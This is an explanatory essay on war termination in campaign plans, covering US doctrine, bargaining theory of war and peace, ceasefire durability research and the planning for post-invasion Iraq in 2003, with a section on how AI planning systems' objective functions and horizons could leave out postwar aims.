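# War termination and post-conflict aims in AI-optimized campaign plans

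## What does it mean for a campaign plan to leave out the end of the war?

A campaign plan links a series of military operations to a strategic aim in one theater of war. For example, a staff might plan an invasion of a mid-sized neighbor. In week one, aircraft destroy the neighbor's radars, headquarters and main bridges. In week two, two armored columns drive on the capital, and by the end of week three the defending army has surrendered or gone home. Annexes set out the fuel, ammunition and number of flights for each day. But the plan does not specify who will govern the country in week four, pay its police or sign an agreement on its behalf.

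A campaign plan that leaves out the end of the war can work as written and still leave the attacker worse off, because winning the fighting and ending the war are different tasks. War termination is the process by which fighting stops and the belligerents arrive at a new political arrangement, called the settlement, which may be negotiated, imposed or tacit. In his essay *Concluding Conflict*, US Army strategist James Micciche distinguishes warfare (organizing and using military power) from war (using that power to get a political result). His example is Vietnam, where the United States had more than 500,000 troops and lost no major battle but still failed to get the political result it wanted.

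Human staffs have long written campaign plans that leave out the end of the war. Armed forces are now experimenting with AI planners, systems that generate, score or rank ways of carrying out a mission, and these could repeat the omission or make it worse. To judge whether they will, it helps to know where in a plan the end of the war is supposed to appear.

### The levels of war and the political purpose

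Military writers sort decisions into four levels. Policy is what the state wants, and strategy is how it might combine force, diplomacy and money to get it. Operations are the arrangement of battles and movements across a theater, and tactics are how units fight a single engagement. In the imagined plan, crossing a river under fire is a tactical problem, while the timing of the air strikes and the two columns is an operational one. Seizing the capital instead of blockading the coast is a strategic choice. The plan barely addresses policy, which here is the wish for a neighbor that no longer threatens the border.

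Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026), the outline of a planning course for mid-career US officers, borrows the theorist Everett Dolman's distinction between tactics, which seek "favorable culmination", and strategy, which seeks "favorable continuation". A battle ends with a winner, but relations between the two countries continue, and the strategist tries to leave one side better placed for whatever comes next. The college gives operational planning the job of reconciling the two aims. The plan above reaches a very favorable culmination in week three but doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

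Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, gave the classic account of how the levels should relate. He distinguished the political purpose, for which a state goes to war, from the military aim, which is what its forces try to do to the enemy. The purpose governs the aim by determining how much force is worth using, which targets make sense and when to stop. Once the purpose no longer justifies the fighting, the state should make peace. A commander who knows only the military aim cannot tell when that point has come. B. H. Liddell Hart, a twentieth-century British theorist, defined the purpose by what follows the war. Micciche quotes him as saying that the object is "to attain a better peace".

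Leaders cannot set the purpose of a war once and leave the rest to the generals, because, as Clausewitz accepted, the purpose has to adapt to the means available. Flavin (2003), in *Planning for Conflict Termination and Post-Conflict Success*, recalls that the United States and the United Nations entered the Korean War to restore the prewar situation. After the landing at Inchon in September 1950 broke North Korean resistance, they decided to reunify the peninsula instead. They changed the end state again after China entered the war and drove their forces south. A plan that commits to a single end state can therefore also be wrong, though this is a different fault from having no end state.

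### How a staff gets from guidance to a plan

A staff starts from guidance, which political leaders and higher headquarters give in varying detail. The Air Force process that Air Command and Staff College teaches then has seven steps. The first is planning initiation. In the second, mission analysis, officers work out what the guidance tells them to do and what it implies, and write a mission statement. Next they develop several courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission. They wargame each one in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, checking that it is feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinct from the others. They then compare the courses of action against criteria the commander has approved. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes the orders.

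The settlement can be left out at several points in this process, most likely during mission analysis or the comparison of courses of action. If the guidance does not specify who will govern, the staff has to infer that task during mission analysis, and under time pressure it may not. In the comparison, the settlement counts only if one of the criteria refers to it. If the criteria are speed, casualties and ease of supply, two courses of action that differ only in how much of the enemy's civil service they leave intact will score the same.

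Wargaming adds another limit because every rehearsal has to end. In the college's final exercise, students brief their commander after two simulated days of execution. That is reasonable for a course on running an air campaign, but it means students judge their plan without seeing what would happen on the third day, let alone in the third month.

### Termination criteria and end states in US doctrine

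US doctrine does ask planners to think about the end of a war. The main text is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, which covers planning that involves more than one military service. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page calls it "the keystone document for joint planning". The current edition is dated 1 July 2025. The *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a Joint Chiefs of Staff chart from March 2025, lists a military access card as a requirement for reading current joint publications online, so outsiders know the text mostly through earlier editions and the schools that teach it.

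In the 2011 edition, termination criteria are standards that the president or the secretary of defense approves and that must be met before an operation can conclude. The end state is the set of conditions that a plan requires when the operation is over. Both belong to operational design, the thinking that comes before any course of action, and the 2011 edition put termination first in its list of design elements. In Air Command and Staff College's lessons on the 2025 edition, design still comes first. Students write a problem statement that captures the tension between "the current and desired end states" before they draft courses of action.

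Doctrine also distinguishes a military end state from a political one. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, planning at the operational level turns national guidance into activities aimed at objectives and at "attaining the military end state". The 2011 edition described the military end state as the point beyond which the president no longer needs armed force as the main means of reaching the remaining national objectives. Some national objectives will therefore still be unmet when the military ones are complete, and the political end state may still be far off.

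The doctrinal idea of termination is also narrow. Flavin, a retired colonel at the Army's Peacekeeping Institute when he wrote, defines conflict termination as "the formal end of fighting, not the end of conflict". In the US and NATO doctrine he cites, a beaten opponent might accept defeat or turn to guerrilla warfare. By that definition, a campaign could meet its termination criteria even as an insurgency was beginning.

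Since 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff have described joint doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgment paramount in all situations. An older publication that Flavin quotes, JP 5-00.1, told the president and the defense secretary to "clearly describe the desired end state" before committing forces. If they failed to supply termination criteria, it said only that the commander "should request guidance or clarification". A commander who asks and gets a vague answer, or none, may plan anyway. Flavin calls the clear end state "more the ideal than the reality". Staffs in allied countries use a parallel text, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026).

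Vagueness about the end of a war can be useful, because the enemy can wait out a precise public deadline. Flavin recounts that in Somalia, General Mohammed Farrah Aideed could wait out the time limit Washington had set for its troops and then resume his bid for power. NATO's first force in Bosnia also had a time limit, but its successor replaced the end date with an end state. A broad end state that leaders revise as the war goes on may work better than a detailed one that nobody dares to change, but somebody still has to define it and turn it into tasks.

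### What an AI planner optimizes

A human staff can notice a problem that its criteria leave out. For example, an officer may look at the top-scoring course of action and ask who will run the waterworks. Software that picks the plan with the highest score won't make that check unless someone builds it in, so it is important to define the scoring carefully.

An objective function is the formula a planner uses to score plans and pick the best. A simple one might give 10 points for each enemy brigade destroyed and subtract 10 for each brigade lost and 1 for each day of fighting. Fast Plan destroys ten brigades, loses one and takes 21 days, so it scores 69. It also wrecks the ministries and police stations of the capital. Careful Plan achieves the same military result and spares those buildings and the people in them, but takes 35 days. It scores 55, so the planner chooses Fast Plan.

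The planning horizon is the last moment whose consequences the objective function counts. In this example it falls on the final day of combat, so the looting and unpaid police of the following month do not affect Fast Plan's score. One remedy is to move the horizon later. Another is to add a terminal value, which is the value the objective function assigns to the situation at the horizon. Careful Plan wins if a working police force and civil service on the last day add more than 14 points, and loses if they add fewer. Leaving out the terminal value has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is also a judgment, perhaps an unintended one, about what the peace is worth.

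A discount factor is a number below one by which a planner multiplies an outcome's value once for each period of delay. At 0.9 a week, an outcome ten weeks away keeps about 35 percent of its value. A proxy measure is something a planner can count now in place of an aim that is distant or hard to measure. Vietnam is a warning about relying on such measures. By Micciche's account, Pentagon officials turned a flawed policy into tasks such as killing more enemy troops, and the war produced masses of data on those tasks without bringing a feasible outcome closer.

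AI planners come in three broad kinds, and the end of the war can go missing from each in a different way.

The oldest kind of planning system uses search or mathematical programming. Designers write the decisions as variables (which squadron strikes which target on which day) and the limits on fuel and aircraft as constraints, then have an algorithm look for the combination with the best score. The objective function, which defines the score, is written out explicitly, so anyone who can read it can check whether it has a term for the settlement.

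In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, playing a simulated campaign perhaps millions of times and shifting toward the actions that earned higher scores. What it learns depends on both the scoring and the simulator. If the simulated country has no police or civil service, the program cannot learn that losing them is harmful, however long it trains. The trained program is also harder to inspect, because its learned preferences are spread across the numerical weights of a neural network.

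Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, write plans as text. A staff officer gives the model the mission, the forces and some doctrine, and asks for courses of action. The model can favor some courses over others without an explicit formula, based on its training and the prompt. Since doctrine discusses end states, the model may well write a paragraph about stabilizing the country, but the plan may not assign troops, money or days to that work. In some experimental military tools, a language model drafts the plans and a simulation scores them. The simulation's score can then override whatever the draft included about the peace.

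### Three different failures

"The plan left out the end of the war" can describe three faults, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

A campaign plan may leave out the settlement, as the British and French plan for Suez in 1956 almost entirely did. British and French leaders planned their landings on the canal in detail, hoping to unseat President Nasser of Egypt. Flavin lists what they had not worked out: whether they would march on Cairo if Nasser stayed, what kind of government Egypt would have afterwards, and whether it could survive without years of foreign troops. Pressure from the United States, the Soviet Union and world opinion forced Britain and France to withdraw, and Nasser came out stronger.

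A plan may also mention the settlement but give it no resources or priority. Before the 1991 Gulf War, presidential directives set clear objectives for expelling Iraq from Kuwait, but they also listed "stability in the region" as a goal. After the victory, Flavin writes, nobody could say what military task that required, when it had to be done, or how to measure it. Dividing the work can hide this fault for a long time, because each party assumes another is handling the aftermath. In Micciche's account, General Tommy Franks, who oversaw the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told policymakers, "You pay attention to the day after".

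The third fault is that the combat plan destroys what the settlement needs, which can happen even when the staff plans seriously for the peace. Suppose the staff in the imagined campaign adds a good annex for week four that relies on the neighbor's own police to keep order and on roads to bring food to the capital. The strikes of week one have already brought down the bridges and burned the police radios. This problem arose in Panama in 1989. US forces set out to remove Manuel Noriega's government while other planners worked on restoring the country, but the invasion broke up the Panamanian Defense Force, which also did the policing. Flavin counts what would replace that force, and whether a working civil government would exist without it, among the questions that were poorly answered.

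A reviewer checking for a missing settlement would approve the week-four annex, and one checking for missing resources might too. The annex conflicts with the target list, but a reviewer would find this only by comparing the two. A planner that optimizes the combat phase first, then hands the result to a separate team or program to plan the aftermath, never makes that comparison.

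## How do wars end, and what makes a peace last?

In *Every War Must End* (1971), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that governments plan the start of a war in detail but hardly plan its ending, and that military success does not turn into peace by itself. A staff that hands the aftermath to a separate team makes the assumption he was attacking, that the fighting will produce an ending for that team to work on. Political scientists have since worked out, partly with mathematics, what has to change before two armies stop fighting, and have compared the ceasefires that held with the ones that broke down.

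### Plans that stop before the war does

Carr (1973), an infantry officer at the US Army War College, wrote *The Role of the Military in Ending Limited Wars* a month after the United States signed the Paris agreement on Vietnam. He draws heavily on Iklé, whom he quotes as writing that many wars of the century began with "plans that paid little, if any, attention to the ending", and others with no plan at all. According to Iklé, governments put great effort into moving forces to a theater and into particular operations, but very few officers or civilian analysts had time to estimate how the whole undertaking might end. Carr thought this was true of both Korea and Vietnam. He also quotes the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who considered the lack of thought about when to stop the greatest single gap in central US war planning.

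A military victory does not guarantee a political one. *Every War Must End* (2014), an Algemeiner article on the lessons of Iklé's book of the same name, recalls his point that France won militarily in Algeria but still left without a political victory. He thought the same of the Americans in Vietnam.

Iklé still considered military strategy important. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Every War Must End* (2013), quotes three rules from the preface to a revised edition of Iklé's book. American leaders should commit forces only with a clear military strategy. They should not send troops merely to demonstrate resolve, because a demonstration will not make a determined enemy withdraw. They should not bomb targets as punishment if the enemy's forces can keep fighting without those targets. The rules cover what a government should avoid, but not what would make an enemy agree to stop fighting.

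### The range of deals that beat fighting

Political scientists used to explain wars by what the attacker wanted, such as land, markets or prestige. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how the field turned in the mid-1990s to asking why the two sides don't settle without fighting, since war takes lives and resources from both. If one side will clearly win, the other could give up the disputed province at the start. If neither can win, they could agree in advance on a border where the fighting would probably stall.

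Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, models the choice between fighting and settling algebraically. Let the whole stake be worth 1, let p be side 1's chance of winning a war, and let c1 and c2 be each side's costs of fighting, measured against the stake. If the winner takes everything, war is worth p − c1 to side 1 and 1 − p − c2 to side 2. Side 1 therefore prefers any share larger than p − c1 to fighting, and side 2 prefers any deal that gives side 1 less than p + c2. The settlements between those two limits form the bargaining range, which has width c1 + c2 and so exists as long as fighting costs something.

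Suppose two sides dispute a stake worth 100. Side 1 would win it in a war with probability 0.6, and the losses from fighting would be 10 for side 1 and 15 for side 2. Side 1 can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war. Side 2 can expect 40 − 15 = 25, so it would rather give side 1 anything up to 75 than fight. Any division that gives side 1 between 50 and 75 is better for both sides than war.

Fearon needs three assumptions to get this result. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not be risk-seeking, meaning that if they were offered half the prize for certain, they would not insist on a coin toss for all of it. The sides must also be able to divide the stake. This last assumption looks the weakest, since two princes cannot share a throne, and Lake and Wan mention religious or nationalist attachments to territory. Fearon argues that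 states can usually add money or concessions on other issues, as princes did when they bought and sold land. Where they can't, he suspects the obstacle is domestic politics more than the nature of the stake.

The costs in the formula also depend on more than casualties and money, because they are measured relative to how much a side values winning. A government that cares little about the stake therefore has high costs even if it expects few losses. A planner cannot infer c2 from a count of the enemy's tanks.

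The formula also implies that military success need not make peace more likely. If side 1 wins some battles and its chance of victory rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the bargaining range moves from 50–75 to 70–95. Side 1 can now get better terms, but the range is as wide as before. Lake and Wan argue more generally that power affects who gains more from a settlement, but not the probability of war. A planner that scores destroyed brigades is therefore measuring something that can improve the terms of a deal without making a deal more likely. Success can even prolong the war if the winning side raises its demands faster than the losing side lowers its hopes. In Carr's view, the US and UN decision to reunify Korea after Inchon prolonged the war because the communist side could not accept the new aim.

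Fearon models war as a single gamble the sides take once talks have failed. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, objects that nearly all wars end because the belligerents agree to stop while they could still fight on. He therefore models fighting as part of the bargaining, with a settlement still possible after the war starts. On this view, both limits of the bargaining range matter throughout a campaign, and each operation may move them.

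### When the two sides disagree about who will win

Now suppose side 2 wrongly puts side 1's chance of winning at 0.3. It expects 70 − 15 = 55 from war, so it offers side 1 at most 45. Side 1 knows it can expect 50 from fighting, so it refuses. The war goes on until fighting corrects side 2's belief.

A partial correction can be enough. Side 2 will offer 50 once it puts side 1's chance of winning at 0.35, still far below the true 0.6. In this example, a deal exists as long as the two sides' estimates of that chance differ by no more than 0.25, their combined costs divided by the stake. Higher expected costs therefore allow the sides to settle despite a larger disagreement. In an extreme case from Fearon, two parties bargain over $100 and war costs each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, neither will take less than $80, so no division of the $100 can satisfy them both.

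One side could in principle end a disagreement about relative strength by showing the other its battle plans. But if the other side doesn't give in, it can use what it has learned to defeat those plans. Weak states also have a reason to pretend to be strong, so their opponents discount such claims. Fearon stresses that private information, which one side has and the other lacks, does not cause war by itself. The trouble comes from the incentive to hide or exaggerate it. Strength is harder to fake in combat than in a statement, so fighting can change an enemy's mind.

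Some optimism about winning a war does not come from secret information. Carr describes General MacArthur in Korea and French generals in Algeria and Indochina as convinced that they could win. Fearon accepts that analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, though he puts such mistakes outside a strictly rational explanation. This matters to any planner because a side that overrates its chances will hold out for terms the enemy has no reason to give.

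Combatants also learn less from fighting than the simple example implies. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, points out that in virtually all wars the combatants go through significant periods without exchanging serious offers. He models a government facing rebels whose strength it doesn't know. A weak group that accepts a generous offer reveals that it is weak, and the government may then cut the offer. Weak rebels have reason to refuse because they can't trust the government to keep its offer, so the government cannot use offers to find out how strong the rebels are.

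### Promises that the other side can break

A commitment problem can keep a war going even when both sides have full information. In the earlier case, side 1 wins with probability 0.6. Suppose both sides agree on that figure, but also know that side 2 will rearm during a ceasefire, which will cut side 1's chance to 0.3. Side 2 could then expect 55 from a new war and would demand at least that much, leaving side 1 at most 45. Side 1 can expect 50 by fighting now, so it fights if it cares mainly about the long run, even though both sides would gain from a lasting division at 60.

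The figure is 45, as in the case of the mistaken belief, but the remedy is different. Better information would have ended that war, whereas here the sides need a way to make a promise hold after the balance of power has changed. Lake and Wan, who credit Fearon and Robert Powell with the theory's founding articles, name a second source of the problem. Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, so a side that makes a concession is weaker in every later negotiation.

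In an essay for Rorotoko about his book *How Wars End*, Emory University political scientist Dan Reiter discusses Winston Churchill's decision to keep fighting Germany in May 1940. France was falling, the Soviet Union was on Germany's side, and Lord Halifax wanted to negotiate. Churchill expected Hitler to ask for the British navy and colonies. Britain could not have resisted further demands after handing those over, so he preferred to fight on against poor odds.

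Reiter uses such cases to explain why belligerents often ignore rising costs and falling chances of victory. In the summer of 1864, Northern support for the American Civil War was collapsing, and Abraham Lincoln expected to lose the November election unless he made peace. Peace would have required him to give up the Emancipation Proclamation. He refused because he feared that the Southern states would later break the agreement and demand full independence. A government that distrusts its enemy this deeply may seek total defeat, because an enemy that it has annexed, occupied or placed under a new regime can no longer break a settlement.

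That remedy has drawbacks that the arithmetic leaves out. In Fearon's model the winner chooses its favorite outcome, as if victory gave it control. Reiter notes that a state can destroy a rogue leader's army and then face an expensive insurgency. He also thinks that governments overestimate some threats and that there are less demanding ways to deal with distrust. The United States never trusted the Soviet Union, but deterrence kept the Soviets from attacking America or its allies for decades.

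### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

So far this section has treated each side as a single actor with one set of interests. The political scientist Hein Goemans dropped that assumption in *War and Punishment* (2000), whose main case is the First World War. He asked what happens to leaders personally when their country loses. A democratic leader who accepts a modest defeat will probably lose office but is unlikely to go to prison. A dictator with a strong secret police may stay in power after a modest defeat. Leaders of regimes in between, which exclude much of the population from politics but cannot fully repress it, risk exile, prison or death after even a small loss.

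A leader who expects to be punished for any loss may keep fighting even when the country would be better off settling. Suppose a settlement today would leave the country with 40 of the 100 points at stake, while fighting on offers a 10 percent chance of all 100 and a 90 percent chance of nothing. The country should settle, since fighting on is worth only 10 points on average, even before counting further deaths. But if the leader would go to prison after either a modest loss or a total one, only fighting on offers a chance, 10 percent, of avoiding prison. Goemans used this logic to explain why Germany's leaders expanded their war aims as their prospects worsened. They needed gains large enough to placate people at home.

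An attacker who considers only the enemy country's losses will misjudge a leader who puts his own safety first. More damage makes the war worse for the country but may do little to change the leader's choice. Promises about his own safety might do more, though they conflict with any wish to punish him. Carr saw a related problem in limited wars, where a government on either side that has announced high aims may find it politically dangerous to lower them, so serious talks sometimes have to wait until someone else takes power.

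In *How do wars end?*, the military historian Strachan (2026) follows Clausewitz in dividing a warring state into its people, its armed forces and its government, and observes that each may be ready for peace at a different time. In Napoleon's wars, monarchs often agreed to terms after losing a major battle. From 1807 their peoples, living under French occupation, rejected the outcome and kept fighting. An agreement signed by the enemy's government is therefore less likely to end the fighting if the population doesn't regard the war as over.

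### Talking while the war goes on

Most wars end by agreement, but negotiating does not always bring the sides closer to one. Eric Min's *Words of War* (2025), a study of diplomacy during wars between states over roughly two centuries, finds that talks have become much more common since 1945, as outside powers and international institutions have pressed belligerents to hold them. Many belligerents have used the talks to rest their troops, rearm or shift the blame for continued fighting. Min argues that talks are more likely to bring peace when events on the battlefield have already given the sides a reason to settle.

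Strachan similarly treats peacemaking as part of a war, used to serve its purposes. One side may escalate to bring the other back to the table, or offer one member of a hostile alliance a separate peace to divide it. Fear of a separate peace can also widen a war. In September 1914, Britain, France and Russia promised not to make peace separately, and they expanded their war aims to hold the alliance together. By March 1915, Britain had accepted Russia's claim to Istanbul.

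Even disagreement about the order of steps can block a peace agreement. When the United States tried to broker peace in Ukraine in spring 2025, Russia wanted to go straight to a settlement on its own terms, while Ukraine wanted a ceasefire before negotiations. Strachan argues that outsiders have limited leverage while both belligerents still expect to gain more from fighting than from a deal. He adds that even an unconditional surrender involves negotiation, since the losing side has to accept that it can no longer achieve what it hoped to through war.

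A dispute over a seemingly small issue can cause heavy casualties by prolonging a war, as the Korean armistice talks show. By the end of 1951 the negotiators had dealt with the armistice line and postwar security, and a settlement seemed close. The remaining dispute, over whether communist prisoners could refuse to go home, kept the war going for almost another year and a half. UN forces suffered more than 124,000 casualties, including 9,000 American dead, while prisoners were the only contested issue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from Gideon Rose's book *How Wars End* (2010).

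Rose's explanation is that President Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, felt guilty about having returned Soviet prisoners to Stalin in 1945, and that American power allowed them to refuse to do it again. This is hard to fit into a model in which leaders weigh the value of a stake against what they would lose by fighting for it. The model could still hold if they valued the principle very highly, but a planner would have had trouble quantifying that value beforehand.

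### Deciding what the winner wants

Bargaining theory explains when a deal is possible but takes the sides' aims as given. Rose, a former US official, thinks American governments have often failed to define theirs. He distinguishes the coercive part of a war, beating the enemy, from the constructive part, working out what political order should follow and how to get it. Governments tend to leave the constructive part for later. In *How Wars End*, a 2011 Carnegie Council talk, Rose said that by then they have lost leverage and events have already taken their course.

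Woodrow Wilson lost leverage in this way in 1918. He had wanted a liberal peace before the United States joined the First World War in 1917, but it joined only in response to Germany's unrestricted submarine attacks. Joining gave him a seat at the peace table. But American troops helped Britain and France win before Wilson had secured their agreement to his terms, and once the fighting was over, the two allies no longer had much reason to heed him. Most models of war include only two sides, so they miss cases like this, in which the settlement depends on allies as much as on the enemy.

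The 1991 Gulf War went wrong more quickly. The vague goal of regional stability never became a task for the forces, and Rose describes a casual decision to stop fighting. As Iraqi troops were leaving Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers whether the fighting could end that night. His chief of staff remarked that stopping at midnight would make the ground war exactly 100 hours long, and nobody in the room objected. Several of the advisers' deputies thought the decision premature.

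The administration had beaten Iraq's army and secured a ceasefire, but its only plan for the country's political future was an assumption that the humiliated army would overthrow Saddam Hussein and install a less reckless strongman. Instead, Shiites in the south and Kurds in the north rebelled, and Saddam kept enough control of his security forces to crush them. The United States drifted into containing Iraq for the next decade, which it had wanted to avoid.

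Rose proposes numbering the phases of a war backwards. Planners would first describe the situation they want at the end, then ask what must be true just before that, and continue back to the opening strikes. *And the Clocks Were Striking Thirteen*, an earlier article in *Policy Sciences*, likewise recommends that planning for peace start with the war or before it, since officers will otherwise run the war by purely military criteria. In 1991, Rose's method would have forced planners to write down who was to govern Iraq, but they would still have needed to estimate whether any Iraqi faction would agree. Rose also asks for at least rudimentary backup plans in case the assumptions are wrong.

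### Which ceasefires hold

An agreement can stop a war and still fail within a year. Researchers have statistically compared how long peace lasted after many conflicts to find which conditions are associated with longer peace, but their main results conflict.

In *Peace Time* (2004) and related work, Virginia Page Fortna examined 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945. She found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, even after accounting for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and the balance of power. The useful terms included demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees by outside states and joint commissions to settle disputes. Such terms make a surprise attack harder, help each side see what the other is doing, and stop a border incident from growing into a war.

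In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen reexamined the ceasefires Fortna had studied and came to a less hopeful conclusion. Ceasefires made under third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Peace was more stable after wars in which the battles had consistently favored one side, presumably because both sides had learned what to expect from another war. After accounting for these conditions, Werner and Yuen found little evidence that strong terms could prevent a return to war.

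In *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict* (2008), Stephen Quackenbush and Jerome Venteicher studied a much larger set of conflicts, militarized disputes between pairs of states since 1816. They found that imposed settlements led to longer peace than negotiated settlements or no settlement. That fits Reiter's argument that a thoroughly beaten enemy cannot break a deal. However, militarized disputes include threats and displays of force as well as wars, so the result does not translate directly into advice about invading a country. Peace between two governments can also hold while one of them fights an insurgency in territory it has conquered.

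The running example shows how outside pressure can produce a truce that fails. While side 2 still believes that side 1's chance of winning is only 0.3, it offers at most 45, and side 1 wants 50. Suppose a great power threatens side 1 with sanctions worth 10 points if it keeps fighting. War is now worth only 40 to side 1, so it accepts 45. If the great power later loses interest and drops the threat, war is worth 50 to side 1 again, and it has a reason to attack. The pressure stopped the fighting before side 2 had learned how strong side 1 was.

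Fortna and her critics could both be right, because terms of a given strength can protect a settlement against a moderate change in power but fail against a large one. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the sides agree on 60 for side 1 and 40 for side 2, and side 1's chance of winning a new war later falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Side 2 could then expect 60 − 15 = 45 from attacking, which is more than the 40 it has. If the terms include peacekeepers and a demilitarized zone that reduce side 2's expected gain from attacking by a further 10, it can expect only 35, and the peace holds. But if side 1's chance falls to 0.3, side 2 can expect 45 even with those terms in place, so they no longer deter it.

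None of these studies could assign settlements at random. Outside powers may step in mainly when a war is already hard to end, which would make their ceasefires look less effective than they are. Sides that already intend to keep the peace may find it easier to agree on inspectors and buffer zones, which would make strong terms look more effective than they are. Fortna's sample is also small enough that a few wars between the same enemies could affect the result.

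Individual cases also support more than one explanation. France and Germany brokered the Minsk accords after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Strachan writes that the accords satisfied neither belligerent, and low-level fighting in the Donbas continued until Russia's full invasion in 2022. Werner and Yuen would stress the outside pressure, while someone persuaded by Fortna could point to the lack of any guarantee that Russia feared. The 1973 agreement on Vietnam let the United States withdraw and recover its prisoners. In Rose's account, both the agreement and a changed political mood in America opened the way to South Vietnam's fall two years later.

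The safest assumption for a planner is that a lasting peace requires terms, power and beliefs that support one another. A treaty won't secure peace if the enemy expects to win the next war, and even after a battlefield victory, someone still has to set up any buffer zone and find the troops to patrol it.

### What a plan has to represent

The theory and the evidence on durability imply that a campaign plan must represent four things to deal with war termination at all. A plan can get any of them wrong, but if it omits one, it rests on an assumption about that thing that nobody can check.

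- The enemy's acceptable terms. The plan needs an estimate of the least that the enemy would accept and of how each operation would change it. That includes what the enemy's leaders expect to happen to them personally. The plan also has to state its own side's minimum, or nobody can tell when the two overlap.

- Someone able to accept those terms and enforce them. This person or body must be alive, in contact with the enemy's forces and able to make them obey. Strikes on headquarters and communications can remove that ability, and a campaign that kills the enemy's leaders, as in Iran in 2026, may remove the people who could have agreed to stop. *And the Clocks Were Striking Thirteen* raises the same danger for nuclear war, in which leaders with the authority to make peace might lose contact with their own troops.

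- Guarantees. The plan should say what would keep each side from returning to war if the balance of power changed, who would provide it and for how long. A guarantee that depends on a foreign government's attention should count for less in the later years.

- Forces for the aftermath. Someone has to patrol the buffer zone, police the towns and respond if part of the population fights on, as insurgents did in Iraq after 2003. The plan has to reserve troops, money and transport for this work before the combat phase uses them up.

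## What went wrong in planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion?

A coalition led by the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove Saddam Hussein. Baghdad fell on 9 April, after about three weeks of major combat. The coalition had no one ready to govern the country and too few troops ready to keep order in the meantime. By the end of the year it was fighting an insurgency.

At least eight government bodies worked on postwar Iraq before the invasion, and several of them predicted much of what happened. *After Saddam* (2008), by Nora Bensahel and colleagues at RAND, is the fullest study of the planning record, and it rejects the common explanation that nobody had planned for the aftermath. The US Army sponsored the research, which draws on government documents and interviews with officials and ended in September 2004. Rathmell (2005), one of the co-authors, also writes in *Planning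 post-conflict reconstruction in Iraq* that plans and planning processes existed, and he thinks critics should ask how good they were.

### The invasion plan and its fourth phase

On 27 November 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, to prepare a plan for removing Saddam Hussein by force. Its commander, General Tommy Franks, began planning with a handful of officers. Their campaign plan, OPLAN 1003V, had four phases. The first two covered gathering international support, moving forces and preparing the battlefield. Phase III covered major combat, and Phase IV covered everything after it.

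Franks presented the concept to President George W. Bush on 28 December 2001. His prepared briefing did not discuss phases, and according to RAND he showed the slides on them only because Secretary of State Colin Powell asked a question. The Phase IV slide listed the duration as unknown, and Franks spoke of "years, not months". The intended end state was an Iraq with a representative government and no weapons of mass destruction, able to defend its borders and keep order at home. The plan included this political end state more than a year before the war, but it did not explain how Iraq would get from the fall of one government to the establishment of another.

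In August 2002 Franks warned Bush and the National Security Council about "catastrophic success", meaning a collapse of the Iraqi regime so sudden that lawlessness followed. The council agreed that if this happened, the troops would continue until they had restored order. Franks expected to need up to 250,000 troops, and his plan called for reinforcements to keep arriving after the main fighting ended. He also tied the US exit to effective Iraqi government rather than a date.

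Much of this comes from Franks's memoir, published after the occupation had gone badly, when he had reason to stress his foresight. Even so, RAND's researchers could not find in the memoir any specific mission for US forces in Phase IV, which Franks wanted to leave to Washington. Members of his staff argued that rebuilding could not begin without security, while he thought public works and jobs would produce security.

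Central Command planned to form a paramilitary force from the better units of the defeated Iraqi army, an approach it believed had worked in Afghanistan. RAND doubts that the comparison held, because Iraq was far more urban, had deep divisions among three large ethnic and religious groups, and had no successor government waiting.

The command did not finish its detailed plan for Phase IV, OPLAN IRAQI RECONSTRUCTION, until the end of April 2003, after looters had wrecked much of what the bombing had left intact. The plan provided no forces beyond those that had just fought the war, and it assigned them to support a civilian reconstruction effort that had barely begun.

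### A warning from inside the land command

The land headquarters under Central Command was primarily responsible for the first part of Phase IV. Its head of policy and plans, Colonel Kevin Benson, saw early in 2002 that planning for the aftermath needed more work. For months, though, he was the only officer in the headquarters below the rank of brigadier general with access to the main war plan. His team could not build a full supporting plan until Central Command lowered the war plan's classification in October 2002.

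The team then wrote COBRA II, the plan for the ground campaign, and tested it in wargames. Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson, the team's chief of intelligence planning, ran a red team to look for weaknesses. He later described the result in *Central but Inadequate*, a paper for the National Defense University that RAND quotes at length. By mid-February 2003, some planners had concluded that the campaign "would produce conditions at odds with meeting the strategic objectives".

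The attack was "specifically designed to break all control mechanisms of the regime", so that Iraqi forces could not mount an organized defense. But a dictatorship controls its police, ministries and borders through the same mechanisms, so the planners expected a period after the collapse when nobody would be in control. They thought this would be the most dangerous time for US strategic aims. The threats they listed were terrorists entering the country, rising crime, action by former members of the regime and the loss of any weapons of mass destruction. They wanted plans to control the borders, a list of sites to protect at once and enough resources to restore control quickly.

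These measures needed troops in particular places, but if the ground war went as fast as some expected, the troops would be somewhere else when the regime fell. In February, the planners took the problem to Lieutenant General David McKiernan, the land commander. He kept the combat plan because he considered the Iraqi army the greatest immediate threat to his forces. He did not have enough troops both to fight that army and to prepare for its collapse, so he accepted the risk in early Phase IV, and nobody on the staff raised the matter again.

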